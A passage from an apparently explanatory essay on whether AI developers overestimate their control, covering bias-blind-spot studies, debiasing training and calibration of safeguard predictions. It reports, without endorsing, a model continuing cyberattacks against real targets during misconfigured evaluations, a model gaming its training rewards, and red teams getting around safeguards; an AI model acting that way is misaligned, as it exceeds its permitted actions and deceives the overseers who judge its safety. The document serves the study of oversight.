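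Both points looked weaker by September. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also reran the newest model from various points in its record, and it continued the attack in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

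The company's first assessment was more favorable to its models than its second, as one would expect from motivated reasoning. The company attributes the difference to its hurry to disclose. This is also plausible, because it published within a week of finding the incidents. It publicly revised its view about six weeks later, which people determined to defend a conclusion seldom do. One revision is too little evidence to choose between these explanations. A record of many first assessments would help, because haste alone should make some too harsh and others too favorable.

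Ordinary error explains the misconfiguration better than it explains the lack of a check, because staff could have tested the connection before each evaluation with little effort. Anthropic listed this check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. It also observed that an evaluation containing only fictional targets may appear low-risk. People who see no danger in an evaluation have little reason to check its boundaries, and they can miss the danger because their understanding of the problem is incomplete, even if they have no wish to believe the evaluation is safe.

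Researchers could test how foreseeable the error was by giving security engineers the original plans for 20 test environments, including the misconfigured one, without telling them about the incidents. If few engineers picked it out or asked for the connection to be checked, hindsight would account for much of the criticism, but if most did, the companies missed something their peers would have noticed.

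### Insiders who admit the limits of their tools

Some researchers at the same companies show little sign of overconfidence about their tools. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, had long aimed to explain them fully. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that the team was now concentrating on work that could help with safety within six to 18 months. He said that developers might become less able to catch problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team's tools for reading a model's internal activity aren't yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

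Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year before. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe its move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems it could make measurable progress on. This was in December 2025, before any of the incidents became public, so the team can't have been reacting to them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* is similarly frank about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. It treats them as an aspiration and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

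Anthropic also acted on doubts about its control before it knew of the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

However, they didn't cover tests run by outside partners, where the four incidents happened. The mechanics in the fault-tree experiment similarly overlooked half of what was missing from their list. People who doubt their control in general, or in several specific places, may still fail to doubt it where it is weak.

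The public statements also have limits as evidence. Lindsey made his after a summer of incidents, when it would have been hard to sound confident. His team builds tools that inspect a model's internal activity, so a warning that other kinds of monitoring will get worse also makes the team's work look more important. The warning could still be correct, and he supports it with test results from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody can score a general warning about a tool's limits the way they could score a stated probability that a particular safeguard will fail. Such a warning is also not evidence of what the engineers who set up the cybersecurity tests believed when they started them.

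## Whether people who know about biases see their own

People who learn about a bias often conclude that it mostly affects others. Teaching developers about biases may therefore not be enough to correct any misjudgments of control that biases contribute to, though writers such as Yudkowsky and Critch compiled their lists partly for that purpose.

Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success but blaming failure on circumstances. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own tendency to show these biases at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. Stanford students may reason better than the average American, so a second group compared themselves with their classmates. The gap in that group was 0.80 points, compared with 1.44 in the first. Psychologists call this tendency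 to see bias more readily in others than in oneself the bias blind spot.

In one study, reading about a bias did not convince most people who had just shown it that it had affected them. Pronin and colleagues asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. After reading that 70 to 80% of people do this, only 19 of the 79 thought an objective measure would rate them less favorably than they had rated themselves. Fifty said their ratings were accurate, and ten said they had been too modest.

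Many of the 60 who stood by their ratings may have been right. If half of the 91 students were better than average, up to 46 of the 60 could have been right and at least 14 were wrong. The number who were wrong could be lower, though, because most of a group can be better than average if a few members are much worse, as Harris and Hahn showed for risk.

In a third experiment, pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the student with the good score rated the test as more valid than their partner did. The successful students believed that their partner's score had influenced the partner's opinion of the test (5.00 on a seven-point scale) more than their own score had influenced theirs (3.67). The unsuccessful students saw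 little difference between the influence on themselves and on their partners. Similarly, a developer whose model has just passed a safety test might dismiss a critic of the test as biased, without noticing that the result has also improved the developer's own opinion of the test.

People admit to some biases. The students didn't claim to be less prone than their classmates to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Pronin and colleagues think this is because a missed deadline makes the error obvious. Summer Yue's deleted emails were similarly hard to ignore, and she called herself overconfident afterwards. A developer who overestimates her control but has not yet had a failure has no such evidence of her error.

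Admitting a bias doesn't get rid of it. Pronin and colleagues remark that they kept missing deadlines despite knowing about the planning fallacy. In a study that Yudkowsky describes, students finished their theses an average of 22 days later than they had predicted, and seven days later than their worst-case estimates.

### Why looking inward finds nothing

Pronin (2007) attributes the blind spot mainly to two habits, the first of which is relying on introspection. A person examines her own thoughts to find out whether she is biased. Most biases work without her noticing, so she finds nothing and concludes that her judgment is sound. She can't examine anyone else's thoughts, so she judges other people by what they do.

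Suppose an engineer who owns shares in her company approves a safeguard. When she asks herself whether the shares influenced her, she remembers studying the test results and doesn't remember thinking about money. An outsider sees only that she approved the safeguard and would profit from a release. Neither has good evidence about whether the shares influenced her, because her memories could be the same if the shares had led her to read the results too generously, and she might have approved the safeguard even if she owned no shares.

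The other habit is assuming that one sees the world as it is. People who assume this expect anyone who looks at the same facts to reach the same conclusion, so they infer that those who continue to disagree must be biased.

Experiments on anchoring show that people can fail to notice what influences their judgment. In one that Yudkowsky describes, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 or 65, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 15 and 45% among those who saw 65. In related experiments, people typically denied that irrelevant information had influenced them, even though it had.

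Newer evidence for the introspection account is weak. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) found the blind spot again in two experiments with 1,057 people. In the second, participants said they had relied more on how people generally behave than on introspection, even when judging themselves. Those who used introspection more for themselves than for others had slightly larger blind spots, but this difference in introspection explained only about 1% of the variation in blind spot size. However, the study relied on participants' reports of how their own minds had worked, which may be unreliable if introspection is as poor as Pronin thinks.

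Mandel and colleagues favour another explanation, that the wording of the questions produces much of the effect. Participants read that people show a certain bias and then rate how much the average survey respondent shows it. They can reasonably repeat what they have just read, and about three-quarters did rate the average respondent above the midpoint of the scale. But the description tells them little about themselves. In Pronin and colleagues' first survey, students rated a parent about as free of bias as themselves, which fits this explanation because the students knew their parents well.

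The wording can't so easily explain the experiment with pairs, in which students judged a particular partner whose answers they had seen. But that result comes from only 15 pairs, so the question remains open. If Mandel and colleagues are right, the blind spot may matter less outside the laboratory than psychologists have assumed.

Most of these participants were students, travellers or people recruited online. The closest comparison with AI developers comes from surveys of forensic experts, who also judge technical evidence for a living. Mandel and colleagues report that these experts see bias as a problem in other experts but find much less of it in their own judgments.

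### Whether clever people have a smaller blind spot

*Cognitive sophistication does not attenuate the bias blind spot* (West, Meserve and Stanovich, 2012) found that people with greater cognitive ability had a bias blind spot, the tendency to see biases more readily in others than in oneself, at least as large as other people's. It also found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases.

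The New Yorker covered this work under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on LessWrong, says the magazine got the main point wrong. West and colleagues wrote that most biases are weaker in people with greater ability and that the blind spot is an exception. An able person who says she is less biased than average may therefore be right about some biases.

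Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Bias Blind Spot*, developed a 14-question scale to measure the blind spot. In a sample of 661 people, participants rated themselves, on average, about 1.5 points less biased than the average American on a seven-point scale. The size of the blind spot was unrelated to performance on a set of decision-making tests. People who did better on a test of careful reasoning had smaller blind spots, whereas Mandel and colleagues found larger ones in people with greater cognitive ability. Both relationships were weak, so ability probably makes little difference.

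People with a large blind spot also paid less attention to advice. Scopelliti and colleagues asked 178 people to estimate the weights of 30 household objects from pictures. The participants then saw someone else's estimate and could revise their own. Those with large blind spots moved their estimates 16% of the way towards the advice on average, compared with 22% for those with small ones. The difference is modest. Both groups largely ignored the advice, even though combining estimates usually improves accuracy.

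Another 297 people read either an unrelated article or a short text about the fundamental attribution error, the bias of explaining someone's behaviour by their personality when the situation explains it better. People who read about the error made it less often afterwards, but the text had no clear effect on those with the largest blind spots. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a large blind spot can make bias harder to reduce.

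The regression results suggest a less worrying explanation. People with large blind spots may have improved less after reading about the bias because they made fewer errors to begin with. Among people who read the unrelated article, the regression predicts about 4.2 errors on nine questions for someone with a blind spot of 2.5 points and about 5.7 for someone with a blind spot of 0.5 points. Among people who read about the bias, it predicts about 3.5 for both. People with large blind spots seem to have been partly right that they were less prone than others to this one bias.

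### When a list of biases becomes ammunition

Learning about biases could also make someone's judgment worse. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls telling his mother that experts who say they are 99% confident are right only about 70% of the time. He hastily added that she should apply this to herself too, and she replied, "This is great! I'm going to use it all the time!"

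Another acquaintance dismissed experts' predictions because experts are often wrong, then made a complicated forecast of his own without applying the same doubt to it. Yudkowsky calls this objection a "fully general counterargument" because a person can use it against any claim, true or false.

Learning about biases could do harm if it gives people more reasons to dismiss arguments they dislike. Suppose a manager thinks a safeguard is equally likely to work or fail, then hears five arguments on each side, each of which should double the odds for its side. If she counts them all, she stays at 50%. If she wants the safeguard to work and finds an excuse to dismiss one of the opposing arguments, she ends up at 67%. If a course on biases then gives her reasons to dismiss two more, she reaches 89% without having learned anything new about the safeguard.

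Yudkowsky's experimental evidence comes from a 2006 paper by the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge on how people responded to arguments about gun control and affirmative action. By Yudkowsky's account, participants with strong views rated arguments for their own side more highly and put more effort into attacking opposing ones. When they could choose what to read, they chose sources that agreed with them. A balanced set of arguments made their views more extreme. These effects were stronger in politically knowledgeable people, apparently because they could think of more objections.

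This supports the argument about bias training only indirectly, because knowing a lot about politics is different from knowing about biases. Taber and Lodge didn't test whether teaching people about biases makes them more stubborn. It can also be sensible to examine a surprising claim more closely, as a physicist would examine a design for a perpetual motion machine. The danger is that people forget how much less closely they examined the evidence they liked.

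A safety team could bias its own test results without noticing. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 30% of its test runs. The team suspects technical glitches, so it repeats every failed run once and keeps the second result, which lowers the recorded failure rate to 9%. Each repeat may seem justified, and team members might find no sign of bias when they examine their own thinking, but they could see from the test log that they had repeated only the failures.

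Yudkowsky still thinks people are better off knowing about biases. He advises looking for errors as hard in ideas one likes as in ideas one dislikes, and he tries to give this advice before he teaches anyone about overconfidence. Trials of training could test whether the advice works.

### Whether skill with numbers makes people more partisan

Dan Kahan and colleagues (2017) tested whether people also use mathematical skill selectively. They gave Americans a small table of results and asked what it showed. The table was about a skin cream for some participants and a ban on carrying concealed handguns for others. The easy way of reading the table gave the wrong answer, as in this invented example.

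| | Cities where crime fell | Cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|
| With the ban | 200 | 100 |
| Without the ban | 80 | 20 |

Crime fell in only 67% of the cities with the ban, compared with 80% of those without it, although the 200 in the first row makes the ban look effective. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column labels for some participants, so that for them the right answer favoured gun control.

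People who were good with numbers disagreed along party lines about the gun table more than people who were not. Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues summarise the idea in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* as people being less likely to use their abilities when the evidence goes against their ideology.

Such a result can arise even if skilled people are no more eager than others to protect their views. Suppose everyone's first impression of the table is wrong, and people always check an impression they dislike but check one they like only half the time. Someone who gets the calculation right 80% of the time will be right in 80% of cases when the first impression is unwelcome and 40% when it is welcome. For someone who gets it right 20% of the time, the figures are 20% and 10%. Both people check equally selectively,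 but the gap is 40 points for the skilled person and 10 for the other. The skilled person is still right more often in both situations.

Persson and colleagues repeated the test with a large sample in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) and did not confirm the original finding that numerate people reason in a more partisan way. The effect is a difference between two differences, so researchers need about four times as many participants to measure it as precisely as a simple difference between two groups.

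Stanovich and his co-authors (2013) had already reviewed research on myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side when weighing evidence, and found that its size had very little to do with intelligence. Together with the failed replication, this suggests that intelligence or skill with numbers does little to stop people favouring their own side. The stronger claim, that these abilities make people more biased, now looks doubtful. Technical skill therefore doesn't ensure that an AI researcher weighs evidence fairly, but it is no reason to trust her less than anyone else.

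### Why naming a bias doesn't settle an argument

In debates about AI risk, each side can accuse the other of the same biases.

| Bias | Accusation against worried people | Accusation against optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Availability, or judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind | Films have made an AI takeover easy to imagine | They have never seen an AI catastrophe, so they don't expect one |
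| Motivated reasoning | Their careers depend on the danger being real | Their salaries and shares depend on releasing products |
| Overconfidence | They give exact odds of extinction with little data | They trust safeguards that nobody has tested against stronger systems |
| Being swayed by detail | They believe long stories about how AI takes over | They believe long plans for keeping it under control |

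Some of these accusations are probably fair. Yudkowsky, who is worried about AI himself, complains that journalists cite the Terminator films "as if they were documentaries". He also admits that he once gave a 90% chance of AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, which he says later seemed "complete gibberish" to him. On the other side, the surveys of toxicologists give some reason to suspect that an employer's interests can affect judgments of risk.

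*Comparative Bias*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people need to compare the strength of the biases on each side before judging the direction of the overall error. Its author suspects that most people assume others are biased against their position. A longer list of biases on one side may only mean that the other side has spent more time looking for them.

A correct accusation of bias only makes someone's opinion less informative. Suppose half of all systems are safe, and an unbiased reviewer approves 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. A system she approves has a 90% chance of being safe. A reviewer biased towards approval also approves 90% of the safe systems, but he approves 60% of the unsafe ones, so a system he approves has a 60% chance of being safe. His approval is much weaker evidence than hers, but it still raises the chance that the system is safe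 from 50% to 60%. A reviewer who discovers this bias in himself should rely less on his opinion, but he should not treat his approval as a sign of danger.

The reviewer's bias matters even less if he has published evidence that others can check. An outsider who reruns his tests and gets the same results doesn't have to take his word for them, though she should still ask whether he chose the right tests. Yudkowsky makes a similar point at the end of his 2008 chapter, quoting the writer Robert Pirsig's remark that a fool saying the sun is shining doesn't make it dark outside. Yudkowsky also warns that any uncomfortable truth will seem to fit at least one psychological error.

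Some accusations of bias are more useful because they lead people back to the evidence. Yudkowsky's example is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts. In one experiment, a group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the two events together could not be more likely than the suspension alone.

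A critic who says a safety plan relies on this fallacy has to say which steps look doubtful, and the plan's supporters can answer by testing those steps. If the critic says only that the people who wrote the plan work for an AI company, the supporters have no step to test.

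## Whether training in judgment improves calibration

Training may help more than a list of biases if people practise avoiding an error and find out how often they still make it. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested this by comparing a half-hour video with a computer game that took about an hour. The video defined three biases, showed them acted out and suggested ways to avoid them. In the game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions that invited the same three biases. After each level, they saw how biased their decisions had been and worked through practice problems with immediate feedback.

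The first experiment covered confirmation bias, the fundamental attribution error and the bias blind spot. The second used a new game and video on anchoring, social projection (assuming others think and feel as one does) and representativeness (judging how likely something is by how typical it looks). Of the 481 people who finished the training, 388 took another test two or three months later. The table shows how far their bias scores had fallen from before the training.

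| Training | Fall straight after | Fall two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% |
| First video | 19% | 20% |
| Second game | 32% | 24% |
| Second video | 26% | 19% |

The videos taught people more about biases than the games did. In the first experiment, viewers' scores on a test of recognising biases rose from 35 to 69 out of 100, while players' rose only from 36 to 59. But the players' judgments improved more, so recognising a bias and avoiding it seem to be partly separate skills.

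The games also took twice as long as the videos, which may explain some of their advantage. The experiments had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes a later study in which people who watched an unrelated video also became less biased over eight weeks, though not as much as people who played a training game.

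None of the six biases was overconfidence, so these results don't show that the games improved anyone's calibration.

### A racing decision modelled on Challenger

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the first game helped people who didn't know anyone was checking. As part of a course, 290 graduate business students at HEC Paris each had to decide whether a motor-racing team should race on a cold day or withdraw at a large cost. The case was based on the decision to launch Challenger. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed and looked inconclusive on its own. A second showed the races without a failure. Only students who compared the two could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

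The students chose which day to play the game, so some played it before they met the racing case and others afterwards. Nobody told them the two were connected. Most students in both groups wrongly chose to race, but the share was lower among those who had trained (59% of 182) than among those who had not yet done so (72% of 108). The difference was 13 percentage points, though with samples of this size the true effect could be anywhere from about 2 to 25 points.

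Some copies of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* report that trained students were 29% less likely to race. The abstract on the publisher's website gives the figure as 19%, which matches the percentages above.

Because students picked their own dates, more careful students may have trained earlier. The trained group scored slightly higher on a short test of careful reasoning, but the effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores and for grades. They also looked at the 50 students who had played within a day before or after the case, who should have been more alike. The gap was larger among these students, at 50% against 86%. This makes selection a less likely explanation, although the analysis was not preregistered.

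A harder problem is that withdrawing was both the cautious choice and the right one. If the game had only made students more hesitant, more of them would have withdrawn without reasoning any better. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, whether they chose to race or withdraw. The effect of training barely held after adjusting for confidence, which is an imperfect measure of caution because a person can be both confident and cautious. A second case in which racing was safe would have helped show whether the training improved reasoning or only made students more cautious.

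### Whether the gains last and carry over

Korteling and colleagues searched for studies that had retested people at least two weeks after training, or had measured their behaviour in a realistic situation outside it, and found 12. All 12 measured how long the gains lasted, but only the racing study measured whether they carried over to a situation outside the training. Eleven used games, videos or a slideshow, mostly to teach people about the same six biases. Gains from the games usually lasted eight to twelve weeks.

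Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life. They suspected that the business students had learned a "trick" for testing hypotheses rather than becoming less prone to confirmation bias in general. Trained students chose to race about 19% less often, but part of the criticism relies on misreading this figure as the share of students for whom the training carried over. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this mistake, since one study of one decision is weak evidence either way.

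Only one of the 12 studies tried to reduce overconfidence. Aczel and colleagues taught 154 people about a long list of biases and four weeks later found no lasting improvement on overconfidence or any other single bias. With so many biases and so few people, they could easily have missed a small gain.

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), a larger review, reached a slightly more hopeful conclusion. It covered 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. On average, training reduced bias by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a typical trained student did better than about 60% of untrained ones. But every trial either had design problems that could have distorted its results or reported too little to rule them out, and the reviewers saw some signs that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished.

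In the University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), Michael Noetel, one of the reviewers, says that practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain bias. This agrees with the comparison between games and videos. The evidence on confirmation bias conflicts. According to *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an article about the same review, this bias was "almost impossible to budge" through education, although Morewedge and colleagues' game reduced it.

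In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained more than half of the people who assess national risks, such as floods and terrorism, for one European country. The training, a lecture followed by the racing case, took about 40 minutes. Afterwards, both the analysts and a group of master's students showed less confirmation bias. But they were retested on the same day, and there was again no untrained group for comparison.

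Two of its other findings matter more for AI companies. Nearly half of the analysts already knew about cognitive biases, but people with such knowledge were not measurably less biased before the training. Confirmation bias also fell no further in people whose blind spot shrank. A developer who leaves a course more willing to admit bias may therefore judge evidence no better than before.

The largest and longest-lasting gains came from a much longer course. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students in a semester-long critical thinking class with 284 in other philosophy classes. The class first taught each rule with an easy example, then spent the rest of the semester on cases where students were likely to forget it. One rule was to ignore money or effort that has already gone into a project and can't be recovered. On a scale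 from 1 to 7, students rated how strongly such an investment supported continuing the project. The critical thinking students' average rating fell from 5.4 to 1.4, while the other students' average stayed at about 5.5.

Sixteen months later, the averages were 1.9 and 4.2. Only 28 of the trained students answered that last survey, and they may have been the keenest. Students had also chosen their own classes. The surveys used the same format throughout, so it isn't clear that students would have applied the rule to a failing project at work. Bishop and colleagues did include a kind of check that the racing study lacked, by mixing in arguments that gave good reasons for their conclusions. Trained students were nearly as willing to accept these as before, so general scepticism can't explain most of the improvement.

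### What an hour of training did in forecasting tournaments

Most of these studies measured reasoning errors. The best evidence on calibration comes from four yearly forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test before a certain date. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned some of its forecasters to receive training.

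*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11%. The training taught them to start from how often similar events happen, average independent estimates, update their forecasts as evidence came in and learn from their mistakes. Trained forecasters were also less overconfident. Forecasters were randomly assigned to the training, so selection is unlikely to explain the difference.

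Suppose a forecaster says 90% about events that happen 70% of the time. A gain of this size, about 9% in her Brier score, is what she would get by learning to say 83% instead. That is a good improvement for an hour's work, but she would still be clearly overconfident. Miscalibration near certainty also has very little effect on the Brier score, so the result is weak evidence about whether training would help a reviewer who calls systems "99% safe".

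Training was only one of four reasons for the team's victory, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). The others were teams and prediction markets that encouraged careful thinking, elite groups of the best forecasters, and formulas for combining everyone's forecasts. Only the training produced the 6 to 11% improvement. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that people who worked in teams, sharing information and discussing their reasons, were also more accurate. So were people with greater cognitive ability and more political knowledge, and those who spent longer on their forecasts and updated them more often.

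Selecting good forecasters improves a group's results without improving anyone's judgment. Some of the top scorers in any year will have been lucky. If luck accounts for half the variation in scores, a group that finishes one standard deviation above average should finish only about half a standard deviation above average the next year. The elite groups' results reflect both selection and teamwork, so they don't show how much an ordinary engineer would gain from joining a team.

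Seeing their scores was not clearly enough, by itself, to make forecasters more accurate. Forecasters with and without training could see their scores and rankings, yet people who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. People who made more forecasts per question did better, but they may simply have been more diligent.

The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, commissioned a calibration game to train its employees and released it to the public, according to *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*. AI companies could use something similar, but skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters, who are well calibrated about rain, were overconfident about general knowledge. Engineers who practise on quiz questions could likewise become well calibrated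 on those but remain overconfident about their own systems, so it would be safer for them to practise on predictions about those systems.

### Changing the procedure

An organisation can also change how people make a decision without trying to change the people. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti treat changing the process and changing the people as separate approaches in *Mitigating cognitive bias to improve organizational decisions*. A procedure still applies when people have forgotten their training. For example, Davies and Roy-Stang suggest that an AI company could require developers to document several possible risks before choosing which safety mechanisms to work on. Four other procedures often appear in advice about judgment, but the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

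The simplest practice is to write down a prediction before each test. We can't tell from the tournaments whether this helps, because everyone in them recorded their forecasts. People who made such predictions in Moore and Healy's quizzes got no better at estimating their own scores. The stronger case for written predictions is that they serve as evidence, even if the engineers' judgment never improves. If engineers write down beforehand what will count as a failure, nobody can later decide that a cracked turbine blade was only a maintenance problem.

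In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member explains why. Korteling and colleagues cite experiments with a similar exercise, in which people became less biased after considering why their first judgment might be wrong. But these experiments didn't involve teams judging their own projects. The mechanics in the fault-tree experiment overlooked missing branches, which shows why such a team might need help, though a premortem might not have reminded them of those branches. A company could test whether premortems help by having half of its teams hold one before a red team attacks their safeguards, then comparing how many of the red team's findings each team had listed in advance.

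Another procedure is to look up how often similar projects succeeded before considering the details of one's own. In the last tournament, trained forecasters marked which of the principles they had learned they used for each forecast, and those who made comparisons with similar events were more accurate. But they chose when to make these comparisons, and may have done so mainly on questions with a long and informative history. Davies and Roy-Stang cite experiments showing that people give such success rates too little weight, and that graphs can help.

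Deciding which projects are similar can be hard. An AI team could argue that its new safeguard has little in common with the ones attackers have broken, much as NASA officials dismissed the record of uncrewed rockets. A team that chose its comparison group before looking up the group's success rate would find it harder to pick a flattering one.

Outside review seems promising because people notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. However, people in Scopelliti and colleagues' experiment largely ignored other people's estimates, and an AI team might do the same with a reviewer who can only give advice. Reviewers may also need the power to run their own tests. The group that checked the Shuttle's flight software had that power, but NASA's internal safety staff did not. Nobody ran a comparable software project without such a group, though, so we can't tell from the project's success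 how much the reviewers contributed.

### What twenty recorded predictions can show

Suppose an AI team builds 20 safeguards, and a red team spends a week attacking each one. Before each attack, the AI team records a 90% probability that the safeguard will hold. Six of the safeguards fail.

A calibrated team would have expected two failures in 20. If the results were independent, it would have had six or more only about 1% of the time, so this team has good evidence that it was too optimistic. It knows much less about how far off it was, because six failures are reasonably consistent with any true failure rate from 12% to 54%. The team can't tell whether it should have put the chance of success at 85% or 50%.

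The team might easily have missed a smaller error. A calibrated team that says 90% would see five or more failures in 20 tests only 4% of the time, so five would be a sensible warning threshold. For a team that says 99%, the equivalent threshold is two. The table gives the chance that 20 tests would reach the threshold.

| True failure rate | Team says 90% each time | Team says 99% each time |
|---|---|---|
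| As the team stated | 4% | 2% |
| Twice as high | 37% | 6% |
| Three times as high | 76% | 12% |
| Four times as high | 95% | 19% |

Twenty records can therefore show that a team that says 90% is badly overconfident, but they are nearly useless for checking claims of 99%. They are also poor at revealing pessimism. A calibrated team that says 90% has a 12% chance of seeing no failures, so twenty successes wouldn't prove that a team had been too cautious.

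The team would learn more by giving different probabilities to different safeguards, because it could then check whether it knows which ones are weak. Suppose it gives ten safeguards a 90% chance of working and the other ten a 60% chance. If one fails in the first group and four in the second, the results match its predictions exactly. But if five failures were scattered at random across all twenty, the first group would have at most one about 15% of the time, so the team could not yet be sure that it can tell strong safeguards from weak ones.

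These calculations assume that the safeguards fail independently. If six of them rely on the same filter and the red team finds a way around it, the six failures may reflect one mistake. The team should record which components the safeguards share so that it doesn't count that mistake six times.

The company also couldn't tell from the record alone whether the team was wrong because it wanted the safeguards to work. It would need predictions for the same 20 tests from an engineer with no stake in the results.

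A company could detect smaller errors by combining the records of ten such teams. If every team put the chance of success at 90% and the true failure rate was 20%, 200 tests would produce about 40 failures where the company expected 20. The company would be very unlikely to mistake that difference for bad luck. The combined figure could still hide one very overconfident team among several cautious ones, so the company would also need to keep each team's records.

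All these predictions concern one week of attacks on current systems. A safeguard that holds for a week may fail in the second week, or when a more capable model tries to get around it. The team could record a separate prediction for each safeguard's first test against a new model. If its predictions were accurate for repeat tests but regularly too optimistic for new models, the team would know that its record on familiar systems was a poor guide to how well it would predict the next one.
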